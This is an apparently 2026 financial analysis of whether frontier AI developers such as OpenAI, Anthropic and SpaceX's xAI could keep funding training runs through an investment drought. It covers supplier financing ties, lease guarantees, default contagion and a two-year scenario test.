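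If AI revenue fell, SpaceX's computing capacity would be an obvious place for Anthropic to save money, because its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much harder to cancel. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that computing was scarce, so it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. That was reasonable in June 2026. But if Anthropic left because its own customers had cut their spending, other AI developers would probably be in similar difficulty. xAI would get back hundreds of thousands of chips and could train larger models than before, but SpaceX would lose up to $9 billion of income a quarter and have to stop most of its construction.

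### Musk's control

Musk has long held most of the votes at SpaceX, and the listing is unlikely to have changed that. In October the company had 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares. If each Class B share carries ten votes, as at Meta, that class has 87% of the votes. Other shareholders then could not force Musk to keep training Grok or to stop. He could not easily pay for the training himself at the start of a drought, because an agreement made before the listing prevents him from selling any SpaceX shares until 2027.

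Musk's recent decisions point in different directions. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which cost more than three times its AI capex for the third quarter. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) cites reporting in The Information that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind" and that he wasn't used to losing. SpaceX would have had little reason to buy Cursor if it only wanted to rent out computing capacity.

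By November Musk was telling staff to care about how much money each chip earns, not about benchmark scores, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by Faisal. He also warned that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power. He reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The name may have been a taunt to make them work harder. But if Musk still judged the business by earnings per chip in a drought, Grok would have to earn more per chip than Anthropic pays to rent one, and so far it earns far less. SpaceX's ability to pay for frontier training is therefore much more certain than Musk's willingness to do so.

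### A possible merger with Tesla

Musk may soon combine SpaceX with Tesla, his electric car company. In October he called a merger "a good idea" (Sinkewicz, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*, 2026). *SpaceX and Tesla advance talks on record $3.5 trillion merger* (The News International, 2026) reports that five independent directors were negotiating a possible $3.5 trillion deal by late November. Earlier that month the companies had disclosed no agreed terms, according to *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

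If SpaceX bought Tesla with shares, it would gain Tesla's cash without spending its own. Tesla ended 2025 with about $44 billion in cash and investments. If Tesla still had that much and needed none of it, the money would fund SpaceX for another nine months at its estimated third-quarter burn rate. But Tesla has expensive plans for robots and self-driving cars, and car sales usually fall in a recession, so it might need support at the same time as the AI business.

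The merger would probably leave Musk in control. If Tesla's shareholders received Class A shares at October's price, and Class B shares carry ten votes each, Class B would still have roughly three-quarters of the votes. Musk has cited the two companies' overlap in robotics and chip design. Tesla's robots and cars would give him another use for AI models, but also for the chips. The robots and cars may not need a successor to Grok that competes with the best models from Anthropic or Google.

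## How the developers finance and depend on one another

Several frontier developers depend on companies that are also their investors, guarantors or competitors. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, rents chips to it, guarantees the rent on some of its data centers and sells a rival model. When investment is plentiful, these ties let a developer build more than it could on its own credit. In a drought, they could keep a weak developer supplied for a while, but they could also spread its losses to other companies.

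### How a compute-for-equity deal works

A plan that OpenAI (2025) announced with Nvidia in September 2025 is a simple example. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion for a gigawatt of computing hardware, each gigawatt would have worked roughly like this:

1. Nvidia promises to invest, and OpenAI promises to install Nvidia's systems.
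2. OpenAI, or a cloud company that will rent the chips to it, finds a site and orders $30 billion of hardware.
3. As the hardware is installed, Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion for new shares.
4. OpenAI spends the $10 billion on the hardware or on rent for it, so much of the money returns to Nvidia as sales.

OpenAI would still need the other $20 billion from customers, lenders or other investors.

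Both companies can look stronger before any money moves. The supplier can count a binding order as future revenue. The developer can cite the promised investment when negotiating with lenders and may include it in the announced size of a funding round. Once the supplier owns shares, it records them as an asset and reports a gain if their value rises.

Investment promises may not be binding. Nvidia's plan to invest in OpenAI was still unsigned in December 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had said in a filing that there was no assurance it would invest. By February 2026 the companies had replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

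Nvidia has since taken on a larger risk by guaranteeing OpenAI's rent. Jon Peddie Research quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, on guarantees of up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The guarantees cover land, power and buildings for about 4.25 gigawatts. The chips, nearly all of which will be Nvidia's, would cost about $128 billion more, based on Epoch AI's figure.

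The first guarantees should take effect in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Nvidia would probably owe nothing on the Ohio site if OpenAI failed in 2027, but could owe a great deal if OpenAI failed in 2030.

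Nvidia also spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, almost twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, calls the company "double exposed", because a slowdown in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and the value of its stakes.

### AMD's warrants

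AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, pays customers with **warrants**, which are rights to buy its shares at a fixed price. Under a deal from October 2025, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, according to RTÉ. The first batch of shares vests, or becomes available, with the first gigawatt of AMD chips, and the rest vest as purchases rise to six gigawatts, according to OpenAI. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones.

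OpenAI's full warrant would be worth $86 billion at about $540 a share, AMD's price in early November 2026. If it vested evenly, OpenAI would receive $14.4 billion of shares for each gigawatt, almost half the typical cost of the hardware. AMD's other shareholders would bear most of the cost of those shares. Meta has a warrant of the same size, and Colliander (2026) calculates in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that the two customers could together own about 16% of AMD.

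The warrant would be a poor source of money in a drought. If AMD's share price halved, one-sixth of the shares would bring in $7.2 billion instead of $14.4 billion, and OpenAI might get none of them if the price missed its targets. OpenAI also has to find the money for the chips first. It can avoid some of the upfront cost by renting, as in its November deal for 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years, where the cloud company TensorWave has to supply the equipment (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

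Critics quoted by Colliander see such deals as evidence that the AI boom is circular. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research thinks the incentives helped AMD's sales but that customers mainly wanted a serious alternative to Nvidia. AMD's deal with Anthropic fits that view, because Anthropic gets no warrant. AMD will supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of GPUs and invest up to $5 billion in it (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*).

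### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) traces Amazon's financing of Anthropic through Amazon's quarterly filings. Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and $10 billion of its non-voting shares in the spring of 2026, and it may provide $15 billion more. If Amazon pays the full $33 billion, it will have financed about 30% of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic owes Amazon for computing.

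The remaining $15 billion becomes available only as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the offer expires in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. If a drought made Amazon build more slowly, Anthropic would receive less money but would also have smaller bills. Google's offer of up to $20 billion instead depends partly on Anthropic's revenue.

Amazon's reported profit depends heavily on Anthropic's valuation. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon wrote up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion without receiving any cash. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that when both companies carry an instrument at current value, the developer records the investor's gain as a loss. If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon would report an enormous loss but would still have the cash to run its business.

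Amazon would lose substantial cloud revenue if OpenAI and Anthropic defaulted. OpenAI has agreed to buy about $138 billion of Amazon's cloud services over roughly eight years. Together with Anthropic's minimum commitment, that averages about $28 billion a year, more than a fifth of Amazon's cloud revenue in 2025. Amazon also has its retail business, so it could survive both defaults.

Google owns about 13.4% of Anthropic, for which it has paid about $22 billion, according to 中财网's *谷歌深度绑定Anthropic 担保租约利好GOOGL* (2026). At the listing valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, the stake was worth about $200 billion, more than the $121.3 billion Anthropic must pay Google for computing. The stake and the computing payments each give Google a strong reason to keep its competitor in business.

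PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects more deals in which cloud companies finance their own customers. He also asks how long Anthropic can rely on these companies for funding.

### When Google guarantees the rent

Google helps Anthropic get data centers that lenders would not finance on Anthropic's credit alone. Anthropic has agreed to rent a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky from TeraWulf for 20 years, for about $19 billion in total, and Google guarantees the rent. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said the guarantee improved the company's borrowing terms, according to 金融界's *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026).

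智通财经's *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026) reports that Google has promised to cover the rent at Anthropic's five sites with Fluidstack if Fluidstack defaults, which protects the investors who bought the construction bonds. MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) describes a planned $15 billion bank loan to another developer, Nexus, with similar support.

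Google guarantees other companies' data center leases in order to sell its own AI chips, according to Dina (2026) in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*. These guarantees grew from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to $48.0 billion a year later. Google has promised another $27.7 billion, according to Sean (2026) in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*.

While tenants pay, the guarantees cost Google no cash, and its exposure shrinks each year. Google may even profit, since it sells more chips and some data center companies have given it warrants in return. If a tenant defaults, Google pays the rent and sometimes the power bill, but it can take over the building or sublet it. The Kentucky rent averages $950 million a year, so Google's yearly cost would depend on what it did with the site:

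| Situation in Kentucky | Yearly cost to Google |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pays | $0 |
| Anthropic defaults and Google sublets at the full rent | $0, after any gap between tenants |
| Anthropic defaults and Google sublets at half the rent | $475 million |
| Anthropic defaults and the building stands empty | $950 million, plus any power costs it has guaranteed |

Alphabet could afford to pay even if every tenant defaulted. The signed and promised lease guarantees total $75.7 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $7.6 billion a year, or about 4% of Alphabet's recent operating cash flow. But Google would have to pay just as it was losing Anthropic's cloud payments and the value of its stake in Anthropic. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor is most likely to have to pay when it is already losing money for the same reason.

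If Anthropic stopped paying, Google's guarantees would ensure that the building's lenders still got their money, but Google could take the site from Anthropic and use it for Gemini. If a drought began after Anthropic had earned an investment-grade rating and the Kentucky guarantee had ended, TeraWulf's lenders would have to rely on Anthropic alone. Google could also refuse to guarantee new sites at any time.

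### If OpenAI stopped paying

OpenAI could probably pay its bills through most of 2027 without new funding, but most of its compute commitments fall due after that. If it ran short of money then, Oracle would be one of the first companies in trouble.

In September 2025 press reports put OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over about five years, starting in 2027, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. That is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. Oracle has to buy chips and rent buildings to supply this capacity. The table shows a rough yearly budget for Oracle once all the capacity is running. It is based on Epoch AI's figures for construction and running costs, and on the assumptions that Oracle borrows the full price of the chips at 7%, repays the loans over five years, and pays landlords 10% of the cost of the buildings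 each year.

| Oracle's yearly cash from the OpenAI contract | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments from OpenAI | $60.0bn |
| Repayment of $135bn in chip loans | −$27.0bn |
| First-year interest on those loans | −$9.5bn |
| Rent on buildings | −$6.3bn |
| Power and other running costs | −$4.1bn |
| Left for Oracle | $13.1bn |

On these assumptions, Oracle would stop making money on the contract if OpenAI missed 22% of its payments. If OpenAI paid only half, Oracle would have to find about $17 billion a year elsewhere. Its large software business could probably cover some of this, but Oracle would have to stop expanding.

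Oracle's lenders would then demand more interest. If its spread rose by another 178 basis points, as it did in autumn 2026, Oracle would eventually pay an extra $2.4 billion a year on $135 billion of debt.

Smaller cloud companies would have fewer resources to draw on. CoreWeave had signed contracts worth up to $22.4 billion with OpenAI by September 2025. It also has a $6.8 billion agreement with Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If missed payments from OpenAI pushed CoreWeave into default, Anthropic's access to the chips covered by its agreement would depend on CoreWeave's lenders. The lenders would want to keep Anthropic as a paying customer, so the chips might keep running, but CoreWeave probably could not build anything new.

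In an investment drought, chip suppliers would wait longer for payment. Nvidia's customers recently took 60 days to pay, up from 45 a quarter earlier, and owed it $63 billion, according to the investor Tunguz. At Nvidia's latest sales rate, a further 15-day delay would add about $19 billion to what they owe.

The damage would reach developers with no connection to OpenAI when lenders cut back on data centers in general. A data center costs about $14 billion per gigawatt excluding computing hardware, so the $37 billion of junk bonds sold for American sites by late October 2026 would pay for 2.6 gigawatts of buildings. If the junk bond market closed for a year, much construction of this kind would not start, and tenants such as Anthropic and Meta could be short of capacity about two years later. Lenders would probably fund sites with guarantees from Google first.

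How far the losses spread would depend on whether other tenants wanted OpenAI's chips. If OpenAI failed because its customers had moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would need the capacity, and Oracle might lose only a few months' rent. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Oracle might find no tenant at near the old price.

### Cheaper chips for the survivors

A default by OpenAI would also free computing capacity for developers that still had cash. OpenAI's contract with Oracle works out to about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, but running a finished one-gigawatt data center costs only about $0.9 billion a year. An owner with an empty data center would therefore lose less by renting it at a steep discount than by shutting it down.

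A leading lab probably spends at least $24 billion a year on development compute, which would rent 1.8 gigawatts at OpenAI's price. If the price halved, the lab could rent 3.6 gigawatts, doubling its research computing without raising any money.

A default by OpenAI could leave the surviving developers with more computing power at first and less later. It could free as much as 4.5 gigawatts at Oracle almost immediately, while the lack of the 2.6 gigawatts of buildings that lenders had refused to finance would not be felt for about two years.

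The telecommunications crash is a precedent. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganized business for $250 million. But AI chips lose value much faster than fiber-optic cable, so a buyer would have only a few years to profit from them.

Anthropic could be among the main buyers of chips because of its large reserve, and Microsoft and Meta could also buy. But Anthropic would still have to pay the old prices under its non-cancellable contracts, so it might not need more chips. SpaceX would probably lose, because Anthropic could cancel its lease there and rent cheaper chips elsewhere.

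### Who might rescue a failing developer

Suppliers have the most immediate reason to help OpenAI. If it went bankrupt, it could ask a court to let it abandon contracts it could not afford, leaving its suppliers as creditors with uncertain claims. A supplier might do better by accepting lower payments, waiting longer to be paid, or taking shares instead of cash.

Nvidia could afford to give OpenAI more money. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October. It spent $61.2 billion on its own shares in nine months, or about $82 billion a year, which is more than the $65 billion a year that OpenAI is estimated to be burning in late 2026. Supporting OpenAI would help protect Nvidia's chip sales, the value of its OpenAI shares and, from 2028, Nvidia itself against claims under its guarantees.

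But Nvidia's shareholders might object. Osmonbekov reports that Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that returning money to shareholders is a "super top priority". Nvidia's help would also be least certain in a severe drought, when its own sales would be falling.

Amazon would also have to stay under the cap on its ownership of Anthropic. The companies could agree to change the cap, but large purchases of voting shares generally require notice to the US antitrust agencies. This may be one reason suppliers often take non-voting shares.

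An acquirer would want a developer's researchers, models and customers, and could wait for the price to fall. Microsoft has the clearest motive to buy OpenAI, since it already owns a large stake. Google or Amazon could have similar reasons to buy Anthropic. Any of these deals would face a difficult antitrust review, because American law prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

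A buyer could argue that the developer would disappear without the acquisition. To win with this "failing firm" defense, the companies normally have to show that the developer could not pay its bills, could not reorganize in bankruptcy and had looked in good faith for a buyer that posed less of a threat to competition. Review can take many months, and OpenAI might need money before the review ended. Because Google has its own frontier model, it would probably find it harder to get approval than a company without one.

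A large company can avoid some of these problems by hiring a developer's staff and licensing its technology. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024, reportedly for about $650 million. Regulators examined that deal anyway, and a similar one for a company of OpenAI's size would attract far more attention.

The labs' unusual governance is another obstacle to acquiring them. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company is due to elect a majority of the board by September 2027, according to AllMind, although a supermajority of shareholders can override the arrangement. A foreign buyer would also face a national security review.

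**The government** might support a developer to preserve an important supplier or stay ahead of China. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps governments would help finance its chips. She said a federal "backstop", or guarantee, would make borrowing cheaper. Later that day she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. The next day Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, but that these would not go to OpenAI.

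David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that other American developers would replace any that failed. That argument would be weaker if several developers were in trouble at once.

Even a willing president would have limited power to save a single lab. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has had to make emergency loans through programs open to many borrowers, and it cannot legally use them to rescue one failing company. The Defense Production Act allows loans and purchases for national defense, but Congress controls the money. The government bought about 10% of Intel in 2025, mostly with grants that Congress had already funded. No comparable fund exists for AI labs, and OpenAI burns more than seven times as much cash in a year as the government paid for its Intel stake.

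The government could help more quickly by buying AI services or renting a failing developer's data centers. Anthropic might have more trouble getting such help, because the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to allow two uses of its models.

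## Which training plans would survive each kind of drought

If an investment drought began in January 2027 and lasted two years, all six developers could probably pay for their next frontier training run. Whether they could pay for the larger run after that is much less certain. Microsoft could pay for it in every kind of drought, and Google in all but the worst. Anthropic would still have more than $100 billion at the end of the drought, but its suppliers might not have been able to borrow enough to build its data centers. OpenAI would run out of money in 2028 unless its revenue grew quickly or its suppliers agreed to take less.

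### Assumptions

The test applies the funding condition from January 2027 to December 2028, so a developer's money and income must cover its unavoidable bills before its optional training. If the cost of frontier runs keeps growing 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year, a run will cost $4–11 billion at the end of 2027 and $10–37 billion at the end of 2028. There are three possible outcomes:

- **On schedule:** the next run goes ahead in 2027 and the larger one in 2028.
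- **Larger run slips:** the next run goes ahead, but the developer lacks the money or the data centers for the larger one.
- **Leaves the frontier:** the developer can no longer pay its unavoidable bills at some point before the end of 2028.

The test uses a cash figure of $130 billion for Google, close to its level in mid-2026. Microsoft had about $90 billion at the end of 2025 and Meta about $82 billion. The test leaves Microsoft's figure unchanged but lowers Meta's to $60 billion because Meta planned heavy spending in late 2026. OpenAI's $110 billion is halfway between the cautious and generous estimates of its reserves. It is a guess because OpenAI does not disclose its cash position (Sharp 2026, *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*). SpaceX's $55 billion is near the middle of a range from $39 billion to $72 billion, and the actual amount depends on how much of its cash it moved into securities.

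**Operating cash flow.** Revenue stays at its latest level unless the scenario lowers it. SpaceX receives Anthropic's full rent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing, so the table shows their cash flow before computing costs, which appear in the next column. For OpenAI, that is $50 billion of revenue minus about $30 billion of other costs. The $30 billion is OpenAI's total cash spending for 2026, about $80 billion, minus the $50 billion that its president, Greg Brockman, testified it would spend on compute that year, according to Epoch AI.

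Each developer has spending it cannot cut. Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX must keep up 75% of their third-quarter capital spending, because a half-built data center is expensive to abandon. Anthropic must pay its scheduled commitments, $82 billion in 2027 and $117 billion in 2028. OpenAI must pay $85 billion for computing in 2027, the same annual rate as in late 2026, and $120 billion in 2028. OpenAI's 2028 figure may be too low, because its commitments imply a much higher annual average from 2028 to 2030.

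**Planned construction.** Google plans to spend about $300 billion a year. At the rates they planned for late 2026, Microsoft would spend about $200 billion a year and Meta about $216 billion. A company counts as on schedule if it can pay for at least three-quarters of its plan, because it could give its AI lab first use of new capacity. That threshold is arbitrary, and Google and Meta are both close to it.

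**Falling revenue.** In this test, Google, Microsoft and Meta lose 10% of their revenue, with no savings on costs. Google would lose about that much if Search revenue fell 10% and AI labs, which account for a fifth of Google Cloud's revenue, stopped paying. For Microsoft, the loss is slightly less than all of its income from OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic lose 30% because their customers can leave more easily. Anthropic also ends its lease with SpaceX in the spring of 2027, but the test doesn't include the savings.

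### Results

An asterisk marks an outcome that would change if the developer's cash, operating cash flow or unavoidable spending were a quarter higher or lower.

| Developer | Cash and credit | Yearly operating cash flow | Yearly spending it cannot cut | Equity drought | Full capital freeze | Freeze with falling revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $90bn | $232bn | $136bn | On schedule | On schedule | On schedule |
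| Google | $130bn | $180bn | $154bn | On schedule | On schedule* | Larger run slips* |
| Meta | $60bn | $129bn | $105bn | On schedule | Larger run slips* | Larger run slips |
| Anthropic | $260bn | $50bn before computing | $100bn | On schedule | Larger run slips | Larger run slips |
| SpaceX (xAI) | $55bn | $36bn | $59bn | Larger run slips | Larger run slips* | Leaves in early 2028 |
| OpenAI | $110bn | $20bn before computing | $103bn | Larger run slips* | Leaves in mid-2028 | Leaves in early 2028 |

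Microsoft's row shows only what the company could afford, and it might still choose to buy models from another developer. The test also leaves out rent on $329.1 billion of data center leases that Microsoft had signed but that had not started by June. If those leases ran for fifteen years, they would cost about $22 billion a year, which Microsoft could still pay.

In a full capital freeze, Google could pay for 82% of its construction plan and Meta for 74%, if both used up their reserves. That difference is too small to mean much by itself. But Google could also delay capacity for cloud customers, an advantage the percentages leave out, while Meta would have to take chips from its advertising systems or from Muse users.

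OpenAI would have $45 billion left at the end of 2027 and would run out around June 2028. It would run out in February under the cautious estimate of its reserves and in September under the generous one. Lower bills would help more than extra cash. If suppliers cut its unavoidable computing costs by a quarter, OpenAI would be only about $4 billion short over the two years.

Growth could also get OpenAI through a drought. If it met its own forecasts, it would burn about $104 billion over 2027 and 2028 and end 2028 with $6 billion left. That would require revenue of $105 billion in 2027, a projection that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) calls unverified. If revenue were a quarter lower and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn $66 billion in 2027 instead of $40 billion. It would then run out of money in September 2028, even if it met its forecast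 for that year.

Recent sales make the forecast look optimistic. OpenAI had expected annualized revenue to rise about 40% in the fourth quarter, to $70 billion or more, but fell short, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The article attributes much of the shortfall to a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. Advertising is growing quickly, from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, but is still only about 6% of revenue.

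Anthropic would finish a full capital freeze with about $161 billion, or $121 billion if its revenue also fell by 30%. The test's two-year limit makes Anthropic look stronger than it is, because its bills would stay just as high in 2029 and 2030. But the test may also overstate what Anthropic must pay early on. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $45.8 billion of longer-term commitments among the $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest is probably for SpaceX, whose lease Anthropic could end partway through the year.

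SpaceX would have only about $9 billion left after a full capital freeze, so a small financial setback would force it to build less. Anthropic might keep renting SpaceX's chips, depending on the kind of drought. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop the SpaceX lease first as cheaper capacity arrives. But if a credit freeze delayed that capacity while Anthropic's customers kept paying, Anthropic would have good reason to keep the lease.

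If Anthropic left because its own revenue had fallen and SpaceX kept building at three-quarters of its current rate, SpaceX would run out of money in early 2028. If SpaceX could instead stop all AI construction at the start of the drought, it would finish with about $39 billion and could train Grok on the chips Anthropic had given up. SpaceX's result in the last column therefore depends on how much of its spending is fixed by contract.

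### Data centers planned for 2027 and 2028

The developers have said far more about their data centers for 2027 and 2028 than about the models they will train there. Anthropic gave one hint in its amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo, where it warned that, based on its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If models speed up research, a delay to a training run could set a developer back further than it used to.

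**Google, Microsoft and Meta** plan to keep building quickly. Fitzgerald thinks they and Amazon will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, up from $720–740 billion in 2026. Microsoft can cover its spending from operating cash flow unless that spending rises above about $58 billion a quarter. Even after using their entire reserves, Google would need outside money for about 18% of its two-year plan and Meta for about 26%. Meta is also counting on outside investors and lenders for most of the cost of its sites in Louisiana and Texas.

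**OpenAI** forecasts that its data center capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, the increase would cost about $440 billion at the price Epoch AI gives as typical, and landlords and cloud companies would have to raise nearly all of that money.

Oracle, which has agreed to supply 4.5 gigawatts, is one of the weaker borrowers among them. FactSet (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P downgraded it in July to BBB−, one step above junk. According to PPC Land, S&P expects Oracle's capital spending to exceed its operating cash flow by almost $42 billion in the fiscal year ending in May 2027, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion. Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus, planned for 2028, do not cover the chips.

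**Anthropic** is planning an even larger expansion. A 22V Research note to investors, *Anthropic* (Peterson 2026), estimates that the company will grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Broadcom expects Anthropic to need 5 gigawatts of its chips in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* that Anthropic is also buying $3.4 billion of gas-fired power equipment for its data centers. That is about seven times its capital spending in the first half of 2026.

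Part of this expansion still lacks funding. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic had promised $895.4 billion by early November, but that $213.8 billion of this was in deals that one side could still terminate or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance. Almost none of the $213.8 billion falls due before October 2027, so a freeze would threaten the later run much more than the next one.

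Two smaller suppliers already look doubtful. Lambda, a neocloud, missed a deadline to secure a lease, so Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with it, according to the analyst Patience. Nscale has yet to find the financing it needs to supply up to $44.6 billion of capacity. Nvidia could help such companies, but it has said its support will be "disciplined and selective" and will come only after they have their own financing.

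Even Anthropic's larger suppliers would have to slow down in a full capital freeze. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the year to September, according to 王. Anthropic could pay for some of the missing capacity from its reserve. The $161 billion it would have left after two years is enough to buy chips for about five gigawatts, if someone else built the data centers. But spending that money would leave Anthropic with little protection if the drought lasted longer or its customers left.

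Anthropic is already short of capacity. Patience cites a November survey by Futurum, a research firm, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous month, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. If new data centers came late while demand stayed strong, Anthropic would have to disappoint more customers or use fewer chips for training.

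**SpaceX** could pay for fewer than three of its planned 10 gigawatts from its cash and two years of operating cash flow, even if it spent nothing on rockets and satellites. Lenders may be reluctant to finance the rest. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He has an interest in saying so, since those companies compete with SpaceX to rent out chips. But CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15% in November, which supports his point about weaker borrowers.

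### Forecasts by credit analysts and investors

S&P expects the largest builders to need outside money even without a drought. *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (S&P Global Ratings, 2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow, S&P's term for free cash flow, at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue will accelerate and capital spending will grow more slowly in 2028, but it does not expect a recovery until 2029.

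A drought in 2027 and 2028 would therefore arrive when S&P expects these companies to need investors most. If a freeze delayed the capacity meant to bring in new revenue, the recovery could come later than 2029. But the companies would also spend less, so their free cash flow might turn positive sooner.

S&P was more optimistic in an earlier report, which used first-quarter data. *Ratings & Analysis* (2026) summarizes that report as predicting that five large cloud companies would start recovering in 2027 or 2028. The forecasts probably differ mainly because they assume different rates of spending. The earlier report projected that capital spending would reach $1 trillion in 2029, while the August forecast has it passing $1.3 trillion by 2027. Adding SpaceX to the group explains only a small part of that increase.

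S&P and Epoch AI disagree most about Microsoft. S&P expects its free cash flow to be negative in 2026, whereas Epoch AI's extrapolation has it staying positive until the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI projects forward the trend between mid-2023 and early 2026 and counts only cash purchases of property and equipment, leaving out the finance leases that Microsoft uses heavily. It also does not model how AI spending might change future income. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive in the third quarter of 2026, which is closer to Epoch AI's view. If S&P is right about 2027, Microsoft would have to slow its construction in a full capital freeze, but it could still easily pay for training.

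The closest thing to a published ranking is credit analysts' ordering of the large companies. FactSet says rising capital spending is starting to create differences between them, with Oracle weakest and the others still far from a downgrade. The rating agency KBRA puts more weight on obligations that do not yet appear as debt. Its *AI Credit* warns that leases and purchase commitments now extend far beyond current capital spending. Counting all of them would make Microsoft's free cash flow look less impressive. But these rankings measure how likely a company is to repay its lenders, and a company could protect its lenders by cutting its AI research.

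Forecasts of Anthropic's revenue vary because analysts make different assumptions about demand. For the year from October 2026, Cape Fear Advisors estimates $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter, and $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace. The flat case in the test, at $68 billion, is below both.

Peterson is even more optimistic about the longer term. He calculates that Anthropic could earn more than $200 billion a year with 7 gigawatts of capacity, even if the price of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) fell from $1.75 to $1.00. But he takes demand as given, and that assumption would fail in a freeze with falling revenue.

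Before Anthropic listed, PitchBook (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40–50%. It estimated that a fair valuation would be 70–81% lower if the margin fell below 35%. Anthropic has since listed at roughly $1.5 trillion, so a disappointing year could leave it unable to sell new shares long before it ran short of cash.

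Pessimists about OpenAI expect a different kind of failure. *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026) describes the writer Ed Zitron's argument that the company is running out of time, and Sharp worries that further trouble at OpenAI could set off a chain reaction among its suppliers. Much of the disagreement is about how fast OpenAI's revenue will grow, since even the test's pessimistic cases leave the company with enough money for most of 2027.

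### How much training would slow down

A freeze would probably affect the number of chips a developer owns or rents before it affected the size of its training runs. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing stock adds about a year to the time needed to build it. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 on past trends, but around 2035 with these longer delays. Epoch AI says labs might still increase the computation in their training runs fivefold a year, because a lab can devote a larger share of its chips to one run.

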